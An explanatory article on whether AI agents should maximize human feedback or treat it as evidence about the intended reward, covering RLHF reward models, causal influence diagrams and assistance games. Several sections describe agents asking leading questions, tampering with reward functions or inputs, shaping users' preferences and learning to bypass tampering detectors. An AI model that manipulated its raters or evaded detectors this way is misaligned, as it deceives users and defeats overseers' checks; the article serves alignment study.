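# Human feedback as evidence about reward or as the quantity to maximize

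## Two ways an agent can use human feedback

Human feedback is information that a person gives an AI system about its behavior: a score, a choice between two answers, or a change to something the system did. Developers use it because writing a formula that rewards exactly the right behavior is hard. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual cycle. A designer starts with a simple formula that seems to fit the user's goals, the system finds an easy way to score well without doing what the user meant, and the designer adds requirements and tries again. If the system instead learns the formula from people, they can correct such mistakes as they come up.

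An agent can try to collect as much favorable feedback as possible, or it can treat the feedback as noisy evidence of what the person wants and pursue that. The two approaches lead to much the same behavior as long as the person judges well and the agent can't influence her judgment. They differ when the agent can affect what she says. An agent that collects approval can raise its score by asking a slanted question. An agent that treats her answers as evidence, and has an accurate picture of how she answers, has no reason to ask one, because the slant makes her answer less informative. Some researchers propose a third approach, which keeps approval as the target but cuts off the agent's influence over it. Researchers disagree about which design removes the incentive to influence the feedback, and about how much one has to assume to reach that result.

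### Agents, rewards and three kinds of feedback

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions to achieve some objective. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning where most of this work starts, the agent acts in steps. At each step it finds the world in some state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. The state and the action together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *policy* gives the probability that the agent takes each action, given what has happened so far. A *reward function* assigns numbers to states, or to whole histories of actions and observations. The standard agent looks for the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. In the running example of *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a small grid, and its reward at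 each step is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there.

Three kinds of feedback matter most here. *Approval* is a judgment of a single behavior, such as a thumbs up or a score out of ten. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) classifies it as critique and notes that it is often binary. In a *comparison*, a person says which of two or more behaviors she prefers. A *correction* changes what the agent did, as when someone pushes a robot's arm into a better position. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) classifies corrections as instructive because they show the agent how to fix an error as well as that it made one.

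Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed how to interpret comparisons, approval and corrections as choices. In a comparison, the person chooses between the behaviors shown. In giving approval, she chooses between +1 and −1, where +1 means that the robot did at least as well as she expected. In a correction, she chooses one adjustment out of all those she could have made. In each case she tends to choose the option that serves her better, with some errors, so her choice gives information about what she wants. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) applies the same scheme to six types of feedback, including numerical ratings.

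The *feedback signal* is the ratings, choices or corrections as the agent receives them. The *intended reward* is the function that describes what the person wants, which the agent cannot observe directly. A *signal-maximizing agent* chooses actions to make the feedback signal as high as possible. An *evidence-treating agent* uses the feedback to update its beliefs about the intended reward, then chooses actions to maximize the expected value of that reward. To update its beliefs, it needs a *human model*, which is an assumption about how probable each piece of feedback is under each possible intended reward.

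It also matters when people give the feedback. In *offline* learning, people give their feedback first and the agent optimizes against the finished result. In *online* learning, the agent acts to maximize a reward function that it is still learning. Armstrong and colleagues point out that online learning turns the person's feedback into a target of optimization, because an agent that can manipulate the person can manipulate what it learns. The agent can't manipulate ratings that are already finished, although it can still exploit errors in them. Everitt and colleagues analyze tampering in the online case. They expect many of their results to carry over in some form to offline training and leave the details to later work. The distinction is less clear in practice. *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* (tom4everitt, Ward and colleagues, 2023) observes that a person has to take in a system's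 output before she can evaluate it, so the output can influence her evaluation even in a single exchange.

### Shaping the feedback and exploiting a bad reward

There are two different ways an agent can earn a high score without doing what the person wants. In the milder one, the agent exploits a badly specified reward. It finds behavior that the scoring process rates too highly, but doesn't tamper with the process itself. tom4everitt and colleagues give the example of a summary that sounds credible but misses key points, which a human rater mistakenly scores highly.

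*Shaping the feedback* means acting to change the feedback the person gives or the system records, other than by doing the task better or helping her express what she wants. A recommender that agitates its users because agitated users click more would be shaping its feedback. *Reward tampering* is shaping that interferes with the process that produces or records the reward.

A second version of the rocks-and-diamonds grid allows both faults. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially rewards rocks. Two tiles hold the reward settings, one for rocks and one for diamonds, and each setting flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on its tile. Another square represents the user, who corrects both settings when the agent visits her. An agent that just pushes rocks into the goal area exploits a bad specification. An agent that steps on the tiles, or detours around the user so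 that she never corrects the settings, tampers. Better specification prevents the rock-pushing but not the tile-stepping, because even with settings that start out right, the agent can get more reward by flipping the rock setting to +1 and collecting everything.

The distinction is less clear with human raters. A confident tone may exploit a weakness the rater already had, or it may persuade her to make a judgment she would not otherwise have made, and the rating alone can't show which. The distinction is clearer when the agent can choose how to ask for feedback.

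### Plan A or plan B

Suppose an assistant has to carry out plan A or plan B for a user. She wants only one of them, each with probability 0.5, and the assistant does not know which. Getting A is worth 10 to her if she wants A, getting B is worth 6 if she wants B, and getting the plan she does not want is worth 0. The assistant asks her one question before acting. A neutral question gets the true answer 90% of the time. A leading question ("You'd prefer A, wouldn't you?") gets the answer "A" 95% of the time, whatever she wants.

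The first assistant maximizes the signal. It carries out whichever plan she names and receives that plan's value, 10 for "A" and 6 for "B". It expects 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 6 = 9.8 from the leading question. The neutral question gets each answer half the time, for an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8, so the assistant asks the leading question. She gets a plan she wants only if she wants A and says so, or wants B and says so despite the leading question, so her own expected value is 0.5 × 0.95 × 10 + 0.5 × 0.05 × 6 = 4.9.

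If her answers were always true, the payment would equal the value she gets. The payment rule goes wrong because the assistant can influence her answers. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process *riggable* when, as here, its expected result depends on the agent's policy.

Now suppose the assistant treats the answer as evidence and knows the percentages above, which make up its human model. If it asks neutrally and hears "A", the probability that she wants A rises from 0.5 to 0.9. Plan A then has an expected value of 9 and plan B of 0.6, so it carries out A. If it hears "B", plan B has an expected value of 5.4 and plan A of 1, so it carries out B. Each answer comes half the time, so the expected value of asking neutrally is 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 5.4 = 7.2. After the leading question, the probabilities stay at 0.5, because a user who wants B is just as likely to answer "A" as one who wants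 A. Plan A is then worth 5 and plan B 3, so the assistant carries out A whatever she answers and expects 5, the same as if it hadn't asked. Since 7.2 is higher than 5, it asks the neutral question.

| Expected value | Leading question | Neutral question |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the signal-maximizing assistant | 9.8 | 8 |
| What the user gets from that assistant | 4.9 | 7.2 |
| What the evidence-treating assistant expects, and the user gets | 5 | 7.2 |

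The last row depends on the percentages being right, and an assistant with a wrong model of the human can make mistakes in this example (see "When the agent misreads the human").

### How to read a causal influence diagram

The arithmetic settles one case. To reason about a whole class of agents, researchers draw *causal influence diagrams*, which show what can affect what, without numbers. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives the formal definition. A diagram consists of nodes and arrows, and no route along the arrows returns to its starting point. Decision nodes (usually squares) represent the agent's choices, utility nodes (diamonds) represent what the agent optimizes, and chance nodes (circles) represent everything else. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node it starts from can causally influence the node it points to. An arrow into a decision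 node is an *information link*, which means that the agent can see the value of the node it starts from when choosing. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) still uses these conventions.

The diagrams help to find *instrumental goals*, which are effects that the agent can cause and that in turn raise what it optimizes. The agent can cause an effect only if a *directed path*, a route that follows the arrows forward, runs from a decision to that effect. The effect can raise what the agent optimizes only if another directed path runs from it to a utility node. Everitt and colleagues prove that in a diagram with a single decision, an incentive to control a variable X is possible if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

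Their example is a recommender that is rewarded for clicks. Its choice of posts influences the user's opinions, which influence what she clicks, so the recommender may have an instrumental goal to change her opinions. They propose rewarding it instead for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of her original preferences. Changes in her opinions then no longer affect the reward, which removes the incentive to cause them. Her opinions may still shift as a side effect, which the theorem does not cover because it concerns only what the agent gains by influencing them.

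If no path runs from the decision through X to the utility, the agent cannot gain by way of X, whatever the numbers are and however capable the agent is. A path does not prove that the agent can gain, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* depend on another. If both plans in the example were worth 8, the diagram would be the same, but the signal-maximizing assistant would get 8 whichever plan she named and would have no reason to lead her. Everitt and colleagues, in their work on tampering, therefore use diagrams only to assert that an instrumental goal is absent. Showing that one is present requires the numbers, as with the 9.8 against 8. A diagram also cannot rank incentives by strength, and its conclusions may be wrong if its arrows are wrong.

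The comparison of the two assistants depends on the case where X affects the utility only through the agent's own later action. The agent may still gain from influencing X in this case, but only by making X more informative. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a system that recommends how many calories a person should eat, based on a step counter, to make her as fit as possible. Raising her physical activity would improve her fitness directly. Changing the step count would not, since the count affects her fitness only through the system's recommendation. The system can therefore gain from making the counter more accurate, for instance through a firmware update, but not from making it overstate her steps.

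### The two assistants as diagrams

In the diagram for the signal-maximizing assistant, a square represents the question it asks and a circle represents what the user wants. Both have arrows to a second circle, her answer, which has an arrow to a diamond, the payment. The answer also determines the plan, and the plan and what she wants together determine the value she receives, shown as a third circle. No arrow leads from that value to the payment. A directed path runs from the question through the answer to the payment, without passing through any further choice by the assistant. The diagram therefore allows the assistant to have an instrumental goal of steering her answer, and with the values 10 and 6 it does have one.

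For the assistant that treats feedback as evidence, the diamond is the value she receives. What she wants has arrows to her answer and to the diamond, and the question has an arrow to the answer. A second square represents the assistant's choice of plan. It has an arrow to the diamond and receives information links from the answer and from the question, which the assistant remembers asking. Because the answer has no arrow to the diamond, it can affect the value only through the choice of plan, as the step count affected fitness only through the recommendation. The assistant can therefore gain from influencing the answer only by getting a better indication of what she wants, which the neutral question provides.

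This second picture has two decisions, but the if-and-only-if theorem covers only one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two workarounds in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. An analyst can hold every decision but one to a fixed rule, although a real agent would adapt the others. Or she can treat the whole policy as a single decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which choice an incentive belongs to. The argument about informative answers avoids the problem because Everitt and colleagues state it for agents that act over many steps.

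Both drawings also leave out an arrow from the question to what the user wants, so they assume that the question doesn't change her wants. That is a strong assumption if the assistant talks to her every day. With that arrow added, the assistant that treats feedback as evidence can use its question to change what she wants, and so change the value it maximizes. It could then gain by getting her to want plan A, which is worth 10 to a user who wants it, while plan B is worth only 6.

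## Maximizing the feedback signal

The signal-maximizing assistant in the plan A example served its user badly because it could choose a question that distorted her answer. Even so, most reinforcement learning maximizes whatever number the agent receives, and this approach has advantages.

### The case for maximizing

A signal-maximizing agent doesn't need a model of the human. The assistant that treats feedback as evidence could choose well only because it knew how often each question gets a true answer. It could not have learned those percentages by trial and error, because it never observes what the user wants. Everitt and colleagues point out that the designer therefore has to specify this part of the model. The signal-maximizing assistant observes every payment, so it can learn from experience alone which question earns more.

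Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, note that a developer can take an off-the-shelf reinforcement learning algorithm and use a person's approval as the reward. The only other change is to set the discount factor, which determines how much later rewards count, to zero. This works because a person who approves of an action has already considered its consequences. By contrast, methods that infer the intended reward need accurate estimates of their own uncertainty, which Uesato and colleagues call a key difficulty for neural networks.

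Signal maximization accepts any kind of score, and Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue for making broad use of this. They object to rewards that an expert assigns by judging an action in advance, because the agent then can't discover strategies that the expert undervalues. They prefer *grounded* rewards, which measure what happens after the action. A person can still supply a grounded reward, for example by eating a cake and reporting whether it was tasty, but an expert's prediction from the recipe doesn't count. Exam results, resting heart rate, sales and carbon dioxide levels can also be grounded rewards.

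A single measured signal would not let a user direct the agent toward whatever she wants. Silver and Sutton instead propose a neural network that computes the reward from the agent's interactions with both the user and the environment. If she asks for help with her fitness, the network might combine her heart rate, sleep and step count into a reward, and her reports of satisfaction would adjust the combination over time. The agent optimizes the measurements, while the network is adjusted to optimize her feedback, so a small amount of human data can direct a large amount of learning.

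If the reward turns out to be wrong, people can correct it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system that maximizes paperclip production. Silver and Sutton reply that the reward function could change in response to signs of human concern before paperclip production consumed the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for each other and revise them when someone games the system. They concede that the process, like human goal-setting, does not guarantee perfect alignment.

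### Reward models mix the two approaches

Developers rarely train an agent directly on a person's ratings. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) explain that agents like theirs need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for people to rate. They instead asked people to compare pairs of one- or two-second video clips of the agent's behavior. They fitted a *reward model*, a neural network that predicts a reward for each step, to these comparisons and trained the agent on its predictions. People judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks. A simulated robot also learned to do backflips, which are hard to specify in a handwritten reward function, from less than an hour of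 feedback.

Developers of language models adopted the procedure, known as *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides RLHF into collecting feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimizing the AI system to score well on the reward model. The feedback is used as evidence in fitting the reward model, whose score then becomes the quantity to maximize.

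Christiano and colleagues fit the reward model with the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians have used since 1952 to estimate scores from pairwise choices. Let R₁ and R₂ be the total rewards that the model predicts for two clips. The probability that a person prefers clip 1 is then

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

The probability depends only on the difference between the totals. Equal totals give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives 0.95. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices most probable. If people choose one kind of clip over another 73% of the time, the fitted rewards put the preferred kind ahead by about 1. Christiano and colleagues also assume that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make some errors even when the better clip is obvious, so the predicted probability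 never rises above 0.95.

The formula serves as the human model. Christiano and colleagues note that their method could count as a special case of an *assistance game*, in which a human and an AI system both pursue the human's reward function. In this special case, the human can act only by stating preferences.

This human model accounts for random errors but not systematic ones. If raters reliably prefer confident wrong answers to hesitant right ones, the best-fitting reward model gives confidence a high reward. For this reason, Casper and colleagues warn that reward models reflect human approval rather than human benefit.

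Comparisons also lose information about how much better one option is. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always correctly value type A actions at 1. They correctly value type B actions at 10 in 40% of cases and mistakenly value them at 0 in the rest. They therefore prefer A in 60% of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry fit puts A ahead by about 0.4, even though raters value B at 4 on average. Numerical scores would avoid this error, an advantage for methods that accept any kind of score. But people find numerical scores harder to give than comparisons and often calibrate them poorly.

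Once the reward model exists, the agent no longer treats anything as evidence. Christiano and colleagues fit three reward models, each to a different random sample of the comparisons, then rescale and average their predictions. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm maximizes the average. Averaging does no harm in itself, because an agent that treats feedback as evidence and will never get more of it also maximizes the average reward across the possibilities it considers, weighted by their probabilities.

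The two approaches lead to different behavior when the agent can still learn more. In the plan A example, an agent that only maximized the average would carry out plan A at once, while the assistant that treats feedback as evidence asks the neutral question first.

Christiano and colleagues use the disagreement among their reward models only to choose what to show people. Their system draws ten times as many pairs of clips as people will see and keeps the ones on which the models disagree most. The disagreement does not affect how cautiously the agent acts. Casper and colleagues list methods that would change this, such as keeping the agent away from kinds of states the reward model has not seen, or making the agent averse to risk. Developers of language models also use a blunter safeguard, a penalty for moving far from the original model's behavior. Without it, the models often learn to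 produce nonsensical text.

### What changes when the rounds repeat

Developers usually repeat the cycle, collecting new feedback on the agent's latest behavior and refitting the reward model. Christiano and colleagues tested training without this repetition by gathering all the comparisons at the start. As the agent's behavior changed, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. In the video game Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Gathering comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of exploit.

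New feedback fixed the gaps in the old feedback, which supports the argument that people can correct a bad reward as they go. But a program made the comparisons in this test, and it always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, so the agent had no way to mislead it.

Casper and colleagues explain that developers who collect new feedback too often waste information in the comparisons they already have, but that if they wait too long, the agent moves into regions where the reward model is unreliable.

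Repetition also lets the agent influence its own future rewards. Its behavior determines which samples people compare, their comparisons determine the next reward model, and that model determines how the agent then behaves. Casper and colleagues describe one consequence, *auto-induced distributional shift*, in which behavior the reward model overrates becomes more common in the samples and behavior it underrates disappears. If the samples become too similar, people no longer see the alternatives that would let them correct the reward model's errors.

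This loop can reinforce misleading behavior even if the agent never plans to mislead anyone. If some of its answers happen to persuade raters of something false, raters prefer them, the next reward model scores them higher, and reinforcement learning makes them more frequent. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help if they contain the same mistake. Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF actively encourages misleading behavior when people can be tricked into giving favorable feedback. Researchers have since looked for this in language models (see "What trained systems do with feedback").

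### Changing the reward function or its inputs

A capable agent might also interfere with the reward process directly. Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. In *reward function tampering*, the agent changes the function that computes its reward by altering the program, altering its output, or influencing the feedback that trains it. In *input tampering*, the agent leaves the function unchanged but gives it false information about the world.

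Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves. A capable agent could use it to set its own score, which would be reward function tampering. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer could do something similar by writing an update that always gives it the maximum reward. The agent that steps on the settings tiles in the rocks-and-diamonds grid is a simple case of the same kind of tampering. Everitt and colleagues illustrate input tampering with a hypothetical self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver. The bug lets the car appear to be at its destination, so it stops driving.

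Input tampering can be hard to distinguish from exploiting a weakness in the evaluation. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that developers trained to grasp an object, using feedback from people who saw only two-dimensional images. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, because raters couldn't tell this from moving toward the object. Everitt and colleagues define input tampering as changing the relationship between the relevant facts and the input beyond the range the designers intended. The hand didn't alter the camera, but it made the image a poor guide to whether it had reached the object, so one could reasonably classify its behavior either way.

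Everitt and colleagues claim that a standard reinforcement learning agent *may* have reward function tampering and input tampering as instrumental goals. For reward function tampering, the causal influence diagram has a path from the agent's action to the reward function at the next step, and then to the reward. For input tampering, the path runs from the action to the way the world produces observations, then to the observation, and then to the reward.

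Tampering does not always benefit the agent. If the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state, the agent gains nothing by changing it. An agent that relies on the same observations as its reward function also has a reason not to falsify them, because it needs the information to act well. This reason does not apply if the reward function has its own sensors.

In Silver and Sutton's proposal, the user's satisfaction adjusts the reward function, so an agent that can influence her reports can influence its reward. They note that her feedback can be viewed as the agent's single overall objective. The agent can then gain by influencing the signal that is supposed to correct its reward. Uesato and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied she is and optimizes her answers. It may learn to change her preferences so that she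 is easier to satisfy. A 2025 reply to Silver and Sutton, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them about learning from experience but rejects their plan for steering what the agent pursues.

### How large a bonus makes tampering pay

Uesato and colleagues work out when tampering scores higher than the intended behavior. In their setting, a person approves of each action to some degree, and the agent chooses the action with the highest expected recorded score for that step. The recorded score is the approval plus an offset that depends only on the next state of the world. The offset is L in one corrupted state and zero in all others. The agent might reach the corrupted state by pressing a button that adds points to its score.

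Compare the action that the person approves of most with a tampering action that she approves of less. Let p be the probability that the approved action leads to the corrupted state, and let q be the higher probability that the tampering action does. The expected recorded scores are

approved action: its approval + p × L

tampering action: its approval + q × L

Write D for q − p, the extra probability of reaching the corrupted state, and call the difference in approval the approval gap. Subtracting the first score from the second gives

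advantage of tampering = D × L − approval gap

Tampering wins when this is positive, which happens when L is greater than the approval gap divided by D.

Suppose the person rates the best action 8 and the tampering action 6, a gap of 2. The best action never leads to the corrupted state, and the tampering action leads there 10% of the time, so D is 0.1. The agent prefers tampering if L exceeds 2 / 0.1 = 20. At L = 20, the tampering action has an expected score of 6 + 0.1 × 20 = 8, which ties with the best action. At L = 30, the agent prefers tampering because its expected score is 9.

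The threshold falls as the agent gets better at reaching the corrupted state. If the tampering action always led there, a bonus just above 2 would be enough. The threshold is also lower for an agent that adds up rewards over many steps, because it receives the bonus at every step the corruption lasts. With a bonus of 2 per step and the same D of 0.1, tampering gives the higher expected total once the corruption lasts more than ten steps, if nothing else changes.

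The person can raise the threshold by giving tampering a very low score. With a gap of 50, L would have to exceed 500. But she must recognize the tampering to do this, and Uesato and colleagues note that evaluators typically have trouble recognizing every form of it. Developers could also cap the recorded score. With a cap of 10, the tampering action in the example could gain at most 4 points, so it would have to reach the corrupted state more than half the time.

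Uesato and colleagues choose L after fixing the gap and D, so their proof shows that no finite approval gap protects against every possible bonus. The proof does not establish whether a particular system contains a large enough bonus.

### Isolating the reward process and detecting tampering

One defense is to keep the agent away from the reward process, for instance by running the reward program on a secure machine or encrypting its messages. Perfect isolation would make D zero, and then no bonus would be large enough. Everitt and colleagues accept that these measures can prevent tampering, but they don't expect them to work indefinitely, because a sufficiently capable agent may find ways around most defenses. People can see how the exploits above would increase reward, and Everitt and colleagues see no reason in principle why an advanced learning system could not discover this too.

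Small leaks matter if the bonus is large. With a gap of 2 and a bonus of 2,000, tampering is optimal once D exceeds 0.001. Isolation also protects less when the reward comes from a person's judgment. Encryption can stop the agent from altering her rating after she gives it, but not from influencing her through the output she rates.

Developers could instead train the agent as usual and penalize any tampering they detect. Uesato and colleagues agree that a detector that never missed any tampering should be enough. An imperfect detector can also work against a particular form of tampering. In the example with a bonus of 30, suppose the agent loses 30 points instead of gaining them whenever the detector catches it. The agent then does better by tampering only if the detector catches fewer than one attempt in six.

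An agent that is penalized for detected tampering can look for forms of tampering that the detector catches less often. If it finds one that the detector always misses, it can tamper without being penalized. Uesato and colleagues therefore expect agents to have an incentive to tamper as long as the detector has any loophole, and in their experiment an agent learned to bypass a detector that had worked well in earlier tests. If a detector catches tampering early in training and then stops finding any, developers may conclude that the penalties removed the behavior when the agent has actually learned to avoid detection.

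A simpler use of a detector is to decide after training whether to deploy a system. This works as long as the detector can still find the tampering, and training then puts no pressure on the agent to evade the detector. For training, Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detection with algorithms that don't reward tampering. The penalty then discourages the tampering that the detector finds, and the agent has no incentive for the tampering that the detector misses.

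## Treating feedback as evidence of a fixed reward

Developers can also make the user's interests the assistant's objective from the start and leave the assistant uncertain about what those interests are. Her feedback then matters only as evidence of what they are.

### What an assistance game is

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues for this design with a comparison from economics. Employers have trouble getting employees to serve the firm partly because employees have their own desires. An AI system has only the desires its designers give it, so if it pursues the wrong thing, that is because they could not write down the right reward function. The problem is then entirely missing information, which the machine can try to get.

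An older method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a person's reward function from her behavior, assuming that she acts optimally. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues identify two problems with having a robot adopt the inferred reward as its own. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee every morning would conclude that coffee is rewarding and try to get some for itself. This can be fixed by giving the robot the permanent objective of maximizing the human's reward. The second problem, which is harder to fix, is that making coffee efficiently while a robot watches is a poor way to teach it. The robot would learn more if the person explained the steps and showed it where she keeps the spare supplies, and if it could ask questions, such as what the button with the steam symbol does.

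They therefore model the situation as a game between a human H and an assistant R, now usually known as an *assistance game*. It has these parts:

- a set of world states s, and a set of actions for each player, aᴴ and aᴿ
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for the next state
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
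- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ. Only the human sees θ. At each step, both players see the state, act, see what the other did, and receive the same reward. A thumbs up is one of the human's actions, and it adds nothing to the assistant's reward unless R includes it.

Since the players share a reward, the human has a reason to teach and the assistant has a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items in any mix, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

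Suppose θ is 0.52. If she cared only about her own two items, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04 instead of 1. A robot that assumes she is just working efficiently would conclude that θ is above 0.5. If it began with all values equally likely, its average estimate would now be 0.75, so it would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She loses 0.04 on her own items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Making one of each is better for her whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55, so a robot that assumes she is just working misreads her when she is trying to teach it.

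### With a fixed human, only the reward is hidden

A two-player game is hard to solve because each player's best move depends on the other's strategy. It is simpler if the human's policy is fixed, so that she takes action aᴴ in state s with probability π(aᴴ | s, θ), because the assistant can then treat her as part of its environment. For any θ, the assistant can compute the probability of each of her actions, and from those the next-state probabilities and the expected reward. Only θ is hidden from the assistant, and it doesn't change during the game.

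This is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a one-player decision problem in which the player can't see the whole state. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) credits the equivalence to *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020). The 2020 paper argues that a single policy should both learn the reward and act on it, so that the assistant can plan around feedback it hasn't received yet.

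Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had earlier proved a related result about finding the best *pair* of policies. That problem also reduces to a one-player problem, with one hidden state for each combination of s and θ, and an optimal assistant needs to remember only the current state and its beliefs about θ. The result assumes that the two players can coordinate perfectly before the human learns θ. Real users and assistants can't do this, so the fixed-policy version is the relevant one for them, and its quality depends on how well the assumed policy π matches the user's behavior.

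### From feedback to beliefs

By Bayes' rule, the new probability of each θ is proportional to its old probability multiplied by π(aᴴ | s, θ), the probability of the human's action if θ is true. The assumed human policy π therefore serves as the human model.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a common choice for π, the "noisily expert" person, who picks each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value. For two options this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Suppose an assistant writes reports for a user and thinks she is equally likely to want them brief or detailed. If she wants brevity, a one-page draft is worth 2 to her, three pages 1 and five pages 0. If she wants detail, these values are reversed.

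She might give each kind of feedback as follows:

- **Comparison.** She sees a one-page and a five-page draft and picks the one-page draft. If she wants brevity, the probability of this is e² / (e² + e⁰) = 0.88.
- **Approval.** She gives a one-page draft a thumbs up. Suppose she expected a draft worth 1, and treats her rating as a choice between the draft and what she expected. If she wants brevity, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹) = 0.73.
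- **Correction.** She gets a three-page draft, which she can leave alone, cut to one page or extend to five. She cuts it. If she wants brevity, the probability is e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67.

| Feedback | Probability if she wants brevity | Probability if she wants detail | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one page over five | 0.88 | 0.12 | 7.4 |
| Approves of one page | 0.73 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| Cuts three pages to one | 0.67 | 0.09 | 7.4 |

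The assistant starts with odds of 1 to 1 and multiplies them by each ratio. After all three pieces of feedback, the odds are about 148 to 1 in favor of brevity, a probability of 0.993. An assistant that maximizes the feedback signal might prefer the thumbs up to the correction, since the thumbs up is praise and the correction is a complaint, but the correction is more useful to an assistant that treats feedback as evidence.

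Multiplying the ratios assumes that her three choices are independent once θ is known. If she preferred short drafts that day only because she was reading on her phone, the assistant has counted one cause three times and is far too confident.

### The argument for direct learning

Everitt and colleagues use the name *direct learning* for agents that try to maximize the intended reward and learn about it from data that the user provides. They argue that such an agent has no reason to corrupt the data. Their causal influence diagram has a node for the intended reward, which influences both the user's data and the reward at every step. The agent's actions influence the world and can also influence the data. The argument then goes like this:

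1. The agent can't gain by changing the intended reward, because no arrow leads into it.
2. To gain by changing the data, the agent needs a directed path from the data to a later reward. The path could run straight to the reward, or through the state of the world. Two assumptions rule these out: the data doesn't enter the reward, and it doesn't directly affect the world.
3. The only arrows that leave the data are then information links to the agent's own later actions. As with the step counter in the fitness example, the agent can gain from influencing the data only by making it more informative.
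4. A third assumption is that the intended reward has no influence on how the world develops. The data can then be informative only about the intended reward.

So the only instrumental goal the agent can have for the feedback is to make it a better guide to what the user wants. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy visits her as soon as possible and then collects what she wants. If the grid also contained an untrustworthy source of corrections, the agent would not update on those corrections.

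In the plan A example, the assistant's probability that she wants A averages 0.5 after either question. No question can change that average, because the assistant uses the same human model to predict her answer and to interpret it. The assistant therefore can't plan to become convinced that she wants the more valuable plan.

This depends on the human model including how the assistant's own behavior affects her answers. Everitt and colleagues point out that the noisily expert formula doesn't include this, since feedback the agent has corrupted may not look like the choices of someone pursuing her goals. If the assistant in the plan A example assumed 90% accuracy for both questions, it would value both at 7.2 and have no reason to avoid the leading one.

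The agent also has to account for what it would learn from each plan. It should simulate the plan along with the feedback it would bring, update its beliefs about the reward on the whole simulated sequence, and score the plan by the updated beliefs. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that this can take a lot of computation. They warn programmers against the shortcut of scoring every future plan by the agent's best guess of the reward from past data, because such an agent sees no value in learning.

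### How each assumption can fail

One assumption is that the feedback is private to the agent. Everitt and colleagues call data private if it affects the world only through what the agent does with it. A person who pushes a robot's arm into place breaks this assumption, because her push moves the arm as well as showing where it belongs. The robot may then gain from her push even if it learns nothing, for instance by leaving the awkward part of a job for her. In the general assistance game, the next state depends on the human's action aᴴ, so the assumption holds only for human actions that only convey information. The agent still judges any influence over her by the intended reward, but it may now have reasons to influence her other than to get information.

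Privacy also fails when someone else interferes with the feedback. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward (2022) imagines two people who each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. They want different proportions of two types, and the assistants learn from the preferences they state. One assistant can poison the other person so that she gives no feedback, which changes what her assistant learns and then makes. The poisoning assistant still serves its own user faithfully and leaves that user's feedback untouched.

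Ward's remedy is to have every assistant assume that people's values are similar. The other person's feedback then gives the poisoner information about its own user, which it would lose by silencing her. Rohin Shah, the lead author of the 2020 paper on assistance, replied that this is a temporary fix at best. Once the assistant has learned all it can about the reward, the feedback is no longer useful to it, and it benefits from manipulation again. Ward agreed that this was a problem. Shah's objection is weaker when a single user's feedback really is private, because an assistant with nothing left to learn from her feedback has no reason to influence it.

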